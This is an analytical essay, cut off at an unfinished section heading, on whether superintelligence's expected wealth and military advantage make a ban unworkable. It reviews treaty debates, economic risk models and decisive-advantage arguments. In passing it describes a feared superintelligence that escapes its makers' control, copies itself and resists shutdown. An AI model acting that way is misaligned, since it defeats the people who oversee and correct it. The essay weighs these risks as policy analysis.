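# Whether the economic and military value of superintelligence makes it uniquely hard to forgo

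## The claim, its premises and the distinctions it depends on

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026 nobody has built one, but several leading companies say they intend to. The best current systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some famous open problems in mathematics. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release because it was so capable at cyberattacks, as Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

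Miotti and many others want governments to prohibit the step from such systems to superintelligence. Their main fear is loss of control, in which a superintelligence acts against its makers' will and nobody can stop it. A frequent reply is that a prohibition will fail whatever the danger, because superintelligence is expected to bring more wealth and power than any technology that states have ever restrained. Some who reply this way mean that superintelligence will be harder to forgo than anything before it, and others mean that nobody can forgo it. To forgo a technology is to decide not to build it, with no plan to build it later. Evidence that superintelligence will be unusually hard to forgo may give very little support to the stronger claim that forgoing it is impossible.

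### How the two sides put it

The best-known version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade, while the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let its holder disarm even a nuclear-armed rival.

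He concludes from this that hopes for a safety treaty are "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so the same concern that might lead both sides to negotiate would also tempt them to cheat. The nuclear arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme on either side would have changed little. In a world with no warheads, even a small secret programme could overturn the balance of power, and he thinks an agreement on superintelligence would resemble that world. Lawfare noted when the essay appeared that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. That is a reason to check his forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether his reasoning about treaties is sound.

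Aschenbrenner leaves room for restraint later. He wants democracies to get about two years ahead and use part of that lead to work on safety. They would then offer China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime.

Other writers restated the argument when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the release on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence Statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports development. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers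 and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (republished 2026), lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures.

Three days after the release, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) answered that financial, military and geopolitical interests have too firm a hold on the research for any petition to stop it, and that a Western ban would only move the work to China, rogue states and criminals. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a ban would weaken the economy and national security. In September 2026, Senator Bernie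 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, responded in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible, that many of the direst risks "remain speculative", and that a ban would let China take "a decisive lead".

Advocates of a ban mostly answer that nobody would survive to benefit from superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI development as "a race to suicide". In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, while a superintelligence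 could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. He and Miotti both conclude that no state has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page, unlike the other two, concedes that some state might be reckless enough to try if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power for the builder and a 5% chance of death for everyone. So "no state has an interest" holds only for leaders who believe the risk is well above 5%, and Miotti complains that most policymakers do not take the danger seriously. Much then depends on a state's threshold risk, the probability of catastrophe above which it prefers restraint, provided its rival also holds back.

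### The argument in numbered premises

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Firms and states expect unmatched wealth from superintelligence.
2. They expect it to give its first holder a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.
3. Every technology that states or firms have forgone so far was worth much less to those who gave it up.
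4. The catastrophic risk that decision-makers perceive is too small or too doubtful to offset the prize.

Therefore superintelligence is uniquely hard to forgo.

The prize is everything an actor expects to gain from being the first to build a superintelligence that it controls. Miotti describes superintelligent systems as agents that pursue their own objectives with no human control over their actions, so by that description there is no prize to win. Aschenbrenner assumes that a careful builder with enough time can keep control. The Statement defines superintelligence only by performance, as AI that can outdo all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and leaves open whether anyone can control it.

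Castro states the premises about wealth, advantage and risk in a few paragraphs. Everyone treats the historical premise much less carefully. Mindplex cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and did not get one. Aschenbrenner points to the poor record of climate treaties. On the other side, Miotti observes that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but those are states not using a weapon they had built and kept. The historical premise is about states giving up a technology they could have had, and none of these examples is such a case.

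Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if other things are equal. How hard a technology is to give up also depends on how many actors could build it, whether another technology or arrangement could supply most of the same benefits, and whether parties to an agreement can verify that others are keeping it. Miotti thinks verification favours a ban. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines they require, and satellites can spot data centres that draw as much power as a small city. But he also says that better algorithms and smaller hardware could undo this advantage within a few years. The secret programmes Aschenbrenner describes make verification harder still, because the more valuable the technology, the smaller the violation that inspectors have to catch.

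### From "harder than ever" to "impossible"

The conclusion that nobody can forgo superintelligence needs a fifth premise, that no perceived danger, agreement or means of enforcement within the reach of states could ever offset its economic and military value. Past successes in restraint cannot establish this premise, because they show only how much states have given up so far, and states might be able to give up more. Past failures are better evidence of that limit, but a failure when leaders were only mildly afraid is weak evidence of what they would do if they were very afraid.

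Mindplex comes closest to asserting the fifth premise when it calls attempts to stop the transition futile. Its main evidence is the failure of the 2023 letter, but the letter was a request with no legal force, so its failure is weak evidence of how a treaty with inspections and penalties would fare.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers better support in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. It addresses an old dispute between scholars who think that technology follows its own logic and forces society to adapt, and "constructivists", who study inventions closely and find people making choices. Dafoe argues that each side can be right at its own scale. People have plenty of choice over the details of any one invention, but across many societies and long periods, military and economic competition selects the technologies that confer power. He calls this theory military–economic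 adaptationism.

Dafoe restated the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Technology merely opens a door, he said, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology or use it as they please until one group gains an advantage from it. The others must then copy that group or lose resources to it, so the technology can spread even if nobody wants the result. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

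This theory explains well why a technology spreads once somebody has it. It explains the first builder less well, because until someone builds a superintelligence, there is no stronger group to put pressure on the rest. The pressure comes instead from forecasts about rivals, which can change. Competition also rewards only what strengthens the adopter, so the theory fits poorly with a superintelligence that escaped its makers (and there might be no later round in which others learned from the mistake). A builder that expects sanctions or military strikes may also lose by building. The theory gives good reason to expect that restraint will be hard to sustain under open competition, but concluding that restraint is impossible requires the further assumption that states can never change the terms on which they compete. Dafoe does not seem to go that far, since he says in the same interview that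 a great deal depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of a few individuals.

### Four distinctions

Decision-makers act on perceived value, which may be far from actual value. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the idea that the first superintelligence will rule the world "a false narrative" and says it is driving the United States to overspend and to overprotect its models. If he is right, the actual value is modest, but superintelligence stays hard to forgo for as long as leaders believe otherwise. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the reply to Miotti objects that no one can ban a thing that does not exist, but a government that expects superintelligence to exist will still race for it. The research group AI Impacts includes expectation in its definition of a resisted temptation.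 Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. The motives it studies include risks that the decision-maker does not believe in.

Total value also differs from marginal value, which is what a technology adds to what its owner can already do by other means. A second bridge beside a half-empty one may carry plenty of traffic and add almost nothing. ITIF's case in 2025 rested partly on what present AI systems already do for medicine, materials science and climate research. Those gains show that AI is valuable, but a state that forwent superintelligence could keep them. Several signatories of the Statement make this argument, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says in Hardin's announcement that controllable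 tools can deliver AI's benefits without superintelligence. The argument has some force for medicine or productivity but less against Aschenbrenner, because controllable tools are no substitute for superintelligence if a rival has it and the gap between the two decides a war.

Restraint may be unilateral or mutual. A shop that closes on Sundays loses customers to the shop next door, but if the whole street closes, most of them come back on Monday. Castro's warning that China will not stop because the United States does is an objection to unilateral restraint, and leading advocates of a ban agree with it. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects an American ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament" and asks for an international prohibition with checks. The remaining dispute is whether mutual restraint could hold. That depends partly on whether the powers face a prisoner's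 dilemma, in which each does better by building whatever the other does, or a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint if the other is restrained. It also depends on what enforcement would require. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* identifies as the primary author of America's AI Action Plan, objects that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reports this view in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and denies that the only choices are to create such a body or to let superintelligence be built.

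The last distinction is between forgoing a technology, which means giving it up for good, and pausing, which means stopping development for a time with the intention of building it once it is safe. By these definitions the Statement calls for a pause of unlimited length, since it names the conditions for lifting the prohibition. Its signatories disagree about how to read it. One wrote in Asia Times that it is "not a call for a temporary pause" and called it a global ban, while Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* says that it calls for a pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Ball objected to the condition because he could not see how existing research would proceed under "until proven safe", and said he would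 have stayed silent if the text had simply said that we should never do this.

Few of the proposals would forgo superintelligence in the strict sense. The LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* records the objection that there is no such thing as a permanent ban, and notes that some people endorse one. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan in July that stops short of a pause. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that spreads the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

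A pause should be easier to accept than forgoing superintelligence altogether, because it delays the benefits without giving them up. It may be harder to maintain, since each side stays ready to resume and has to trust the other's judgement of when resuming is safe. For the people who must decide, a very long pause is much the same as giving up the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page suggests that an eighty-year pause might well be enough, and hardly anyone now in office would live to benefit when it ended.

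## The economic value expected from superintelligence

Most of the figures people quote for the wealth at stake are estimates for AI other than superintelligence. Some are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people at most or all cognitive work, and one of the best known covers only the AI of 2023. These figures support the premise that people expect great wealth from advanced AI, but they are a poor guide to how much of that wealth would be lost under a ban on superintelligence.

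### Russell's quadrillions and McKinsey's trillions

The largest figure comes from Stuart Russell, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, leaves aside immortality and faster-than-light travel and estimates the value of giving everyone on Earth a standard of living that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He sets "respectable" at the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. World output would then have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

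The gain is $674 trillion a year. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 5%, a constant yearly sum that continues forever is worth the sum divided by 0.05, or twenty times the sum. This gives Russell's figure of about $13.5 quadrillion. The figure falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. The discount rate matters just as much, since a rate of 10% would halve the original figure.

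This is the value of reaching a goal, and the arithmetic is no evidence that AI would reach it. Russell's reason for thinking it would is that general-purpose AI could apply existing technology more effectively and at far greater scale, without new inventions. The last tenfold rise in world output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell called a similar sum, about $15 quadrillion, the minimum cash value of AGI, and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder the closer we get.

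*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, gives a much smaller figure. To show how much is at stake for whoever gets to AGI first, it quotes estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. That range is the sum of two estimates in McKinsey's 2023 study *The economic potential of generative AI*. McKinsey valued older kinds of AI and analytics at $11–17.7 trillion a year, and generative AI, with the capabilities it had then, at $6.1–7.9 trillion. None of this value depends on AGI, let alone superintelligence, so a state could ban superintelligence and still pursue all of it.

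### Growth from automated labour

Economists who take AGI seriously usually ask how fast an economy could grow with it. In an ordinary economy, people can reinvest output in machines, but they can't use it to make more workers. If AI can do the work of people, they can use output to expand the workforce too, by building more AI.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak. It first argues that AI could cause such growth through a feedback loop. Some output is spent on more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, and the ideas make everyone more productive. The loop weakens as new ideas get harder to find, but growth still accelerates if two numbers add up to more than one: how strongly output responds to more capital (including AI workers), and how strongly the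 stock of ideas responds to more research spending. The second is estimated at about 0.32 from American data, so the first has to exceed 0.68. The first number would be 1 if doubling all the machines and AI workers doubled output.

Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. They take a common estimate of how much computation a human brain does and find that about $15,000 of hardware would match it at 2023 prices. If AI software were as efficient as a brain, an economy that saved a fifth of its income, as Western countries often have, could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year.

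Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They list regulation among the things that could prevent this, but doubt it would last, partly because the incentives to build are so strong. Their forecast therefore depends in part on their doubts about restraint, so citing it as evidence that restraint will fail is partly circular.

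The main argument for slower growth is about "weak links". When a product requires many tasks, the ones that nobody has automated limit output. For example, the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of these tasks, while the dangers may come sooner because damage to a single link can do great harm. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones reaches this view while accepting that AI capabilities will keep improving very rapidly.

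*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds the idea into a model of the American economy. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises the result as possible explosive growth after 75 years. At Russell's 5% discount rate, a dollar received in 75 years is worth less than three cents today. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the paper projects output only 4% higher by 2040.

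Other forecasts are far higher. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that at least 30% is more likely because automation will come sooner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's figure of 30% or more with a scenario by Korinek and Suh, in which full automation takes twenty years and growth settles at 18%, and with a study by Acemoglu that finds only a modest boost. Another 2026 review, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calls such forecasts "radically assumption-sensitive".

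Much of the disagreement is about when machines will take over the last few tasks. A superintelligence would by definition remove most of the mental bottlenecks, but energy, land, construction and law would still slow growth. The weak-link models therefore give good reason to doubt that the largest gains would arrive within the term of any politician now deciding whether to permit superintelligence, though they do not show that it would be worth little.

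### Who would collect it

Russell's figure is the gain to the whole world, and any one actor's gain may be very different. Abraham and colleagues distinguish the two in their model of the race. The country that develops AGI first gets one payoff, and the other country gets a separate payoff, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. Only the difference between the two payoffs is a reason to hurry.

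That difference may be smaller than it looks. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the winner would receive benefits over many years, minus the costs of AI accidents and misuse. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles those risks better could end up ahead.

Even a tiny share of the total would be enormous for a firm. If investors see a one-in-ten chance of capturing a thousandth of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, the expected return is $1.35 trillion. Russell made much the same point in 2024 about talk of spending a trillion dollars on a future generation of data centres, saying that it sounds like a lot of money "but it's not". The RAND report cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment, which is small compared with that expected return.

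Heavy spending by AI firms is good evidence that investors expect to make money, but much weaker evidence of what society would gain. Society could gain more than the firms do if competition passes most of the benefit on to customers. It could also gain less, because a firm that causes a catastrophe bears only a small part of the harm. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* reviews work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the people deciding don't bear all of them.

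Not everyone in a richer society would be richer. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who live mainly on their wages might have little reason to want 18% growth unless they also owned capital or trusted the government to redistribute the proceeds.

### What narrower AI would leave

A ban would forgo only the economic value that superintelligence adds beyond what the AI still allowed could supply. The headline figures therefore matter less than the share of them that this AI could provide.

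Comparing the two headline figures gives a rough first estimate of that share. At a 5% discount rate, McKinsey's $17.1–25.6 trillion a year has a present value of about $340–510 trillion, or 2.5–4% of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion. On those numbers, narrower AI would be a very poor substitute for superintelligence. The true share is probably well above 4%, though nobody seems to have a good estimate of it. McKinsey mostly valued specific uses of the AI of 2023, and a ban today would start from much more capable systems. Russell also assumed that AI would raise the whole world to a rich country's standard of living.

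Russell gives arguments on both sides. In 2022 he wrote that general-purpose AI would be worth far more than a collection of narrow systems, because a single system could design a bridge, improve crop yields or teach children to read without large numbers of specialists to coordinate the work. By 2024 he was also describing a middle way between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff". This was a "formal oracle", which would only choose the next mathematically valid step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. He thinks such systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and could still have enormous economic value, including for safer cars and better medicine.

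The usual reply is that narrower AI may not deliver the largest gains, and the weak-link argument supports this reply. An oracle that proves theorems doesn't decide which theorems matter, run the laboratory or build the factory. If growth explodes only once machines do nearly everything, narrower AI won't produce that growth.

But the same argument implies that the explosion is decades away, which lowers its present value. If weak links matter less, the gains from superintelligence would come sooner, but partial automation would also be worth more, and a ban would leave more of it in place. Either way, the loss from a ban looks smaller than the headline figures, at least in the first few decades. The exception is a superintelligence that quickly removed the remaining bottlenecks itself, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects.

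### How much risk the wealth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether a society with no rivals should accept the danger of AI for the wealth it could bring, if AI might raise growth to 10% a year but might also kill everyone.

In his first model, each year of running the AI makes people 10% richer and carries a fixed probability of ending the human race. To compare the two, he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans act as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so the ratio is about 6. If the annual risk is 1%, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 1% of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption, and a gain of 0.10, so it is worth continuing. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 0.12, so it is best never to start.

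Even at a risk of 1%, there is a point at which to stop. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more in dollars. The cost of another year exceeds the gain once the ratio reaches 10. How rich people will be by then depends on gamma, a number that describes how fast extra consumption loses its value.

With a gamma of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. The ratio then climbs slowly, and it is best to run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a gamma of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a gamma of 3, the total risk is 2%. Jones says the annual risks he uses are "completely made up", but the example shows how much the results depend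 on gamma alone.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at launch, and gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. It also allows for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and for AI that halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
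|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7% because, with a gamma of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. If an average American's wellbeing today is 6 units a year, the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption adds just one unit. Compared with a world stuck at today's income, that would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth is, in effect, another substitute for superintelligence. Without the AI, people would still get about 2% richer every year, which in present-value terms would supply half of the gain. That lowers the justified risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

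Unlike extra wealth, longer lives don't run into the ceiling. An extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before it, and Jones points out that deaths avoided and deaths risked are measured in the same units. This is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when gamma is 2, while going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%.

How caring more about the future affects the acceptable risk depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because later generations would live longer too.

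Economists mostly use a gamma above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing because society would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. If gamma is above 1, the wealth by itself would justify only a small risk. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. The countries best able to build superintelligence are among the richer ones, so they have less to gain from the added wealth.

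Jones leaves out some things that would favour waiting. He doesn't let society spend on safety or delay until the danger falls, and he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would think it much worse. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and after a later correction to its code, pausing is sometimes the best choice. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, however, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

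### The lives that delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction, has made the fullest case that longer lives justify large risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who is also at risk without it, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

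His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. He supposes that with it, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 1 minus 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

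Never launching is the weakest alternative to launching, and Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety research. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have saved four-fifths of them, or about 2% of the population. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the reduction in risk from waiting a year far outweighs the lives lost, and the best delay is 9.4 years. At 95%, it is 15.5 years.

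These figures are a much stronger argument against forgoing superintelligence than against pausing its development. When the risk is high and research is reducing it, a pause of a decade or more is the best choice even for people who care only about living longer. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a pause could become a permanent ban.

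Discounting the future reverses some of his answers. If the risk is 50% and research makes no progress, it is best to launch at once when people value future years fully, but never to launch when they discount them at 3% a year. If life after launch is twice as good, launching at once is best again, even at the same discount rate.

The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges this and says he wouldn't endorse it as a complete view. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer inadequate because policymakers may take the results as advice. He also objects that most people wouldn't accept a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

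In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments are closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to survey respondents who, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. These replies are fair descriptions of how people behave, but they don't show that people would be indifferent to the end of humanity as long as everyone now alive benefited from the gamble. The 97% figure depends on something close to that indifference.

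Narrower AI also matters more to the argument from longer lives than to any other part of the economic case. Longer lives justify most of the risk that is acceptable in Jones's and Bostrom's models, but they may not require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might produce effective treatments for ageing first. He writes that if people could be confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence, since most people now alive could still expect to live to see it.

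## The military advantage expected from superintelligence

A country can benefit from its own economic growth even if a neighbour grows faster, but its military strength depends on how its forces compare with those of other countries. The benefits of narrower AI would be little comfort to a state whose rival had a superintelligence that could disarm it. The military premise, that the first holder would gain a decisive strategic advantage, is therefore more important to the argument than the economic one, and it is also harder to test.

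### From a small lead to a disarmed rival

The expected route to dominance starts with AI that does AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why a small lead could then grow quickly. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI, and both algorithms and chip production are very far from their limits. The leader could hinder its rivals' projects while it built up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

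In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage he expects from superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

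How many years of technology a lead is worth depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress at the normal pace, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months would equal only five years. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of a few months might be decisive. That would require AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it within those months, and the leader would need weapons that take little manufacturing, such as hacking tools.

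Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power deters attack through its "second-strike capability", the ability to destroy the attacker's cities even after a surprise attack. The United States spreads its warheads across submarines, land-based missiles and bombers so that no single attack can destroy them all. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat this deterrent. Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

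*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for this scenario. First, military capability must rise in a rapid or discontinuous leap, because a gradual rise would let rivals build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger early enough to interfere. Second, the leap must leave a nuclear power unable to credibly threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions in order to criticise the case for racing on its own terms, but don't argue that either is true.

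### Who expects dominance

According to Aschenbrenner, states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the more cautious claim that a sole possessor "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

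They also distinguish two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure might achieve this. Only the second kind, a "strategic monopoly", is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. The nuclear balance would collapse, perhaps because every submarine could be located in a "transparent ocean".

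Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, seems to want something in between. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope that a coalition of democracies will "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States had robust superiority in 1991, but it could not have disarmed Russia.

Official American documents also use the word "dominance", but more loosely. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The government's web page for the plan has "security" in place of "military". Neither passage mentions superintelligence or disarming anyone. The plan compares the contest to the space race, which the United States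 won without gaining the power to disarm the Soviet Union.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closer to Aschenbrenner's view when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged the following month that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy. They thought most policymakers in Washington wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

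AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarises a provision of the US defence act that became law in December 2025. The provision creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon to assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, with a report due by 31 January 2027. According to Lawfare, the members are senior defence officials and their planning must cover systems such as AGI. This is good evidence that Congress takes AGI seriously, but not that it expects the first AGI to be decisive.

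Private opinion among officials seems unsettled. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and found none who were confident they could predict how AI would change the balance of power. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

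In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that American actors have invented and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies this story supports. They also doubt that Washington has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia ship some powerful H200 chips to China. Public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes, however. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

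On this evidence, the people who expect outright dominance are mainly in and around the AI industry, while governments have mostly written about a technological lead with military benefits. The premise is therefore weaker as a description of what states believe today, but beliefs can change fast. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds like a winner-take-all contest, though he didn't say what the winner would get. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" could drive an all-out race.

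### Whether nuclear deterrence would fail

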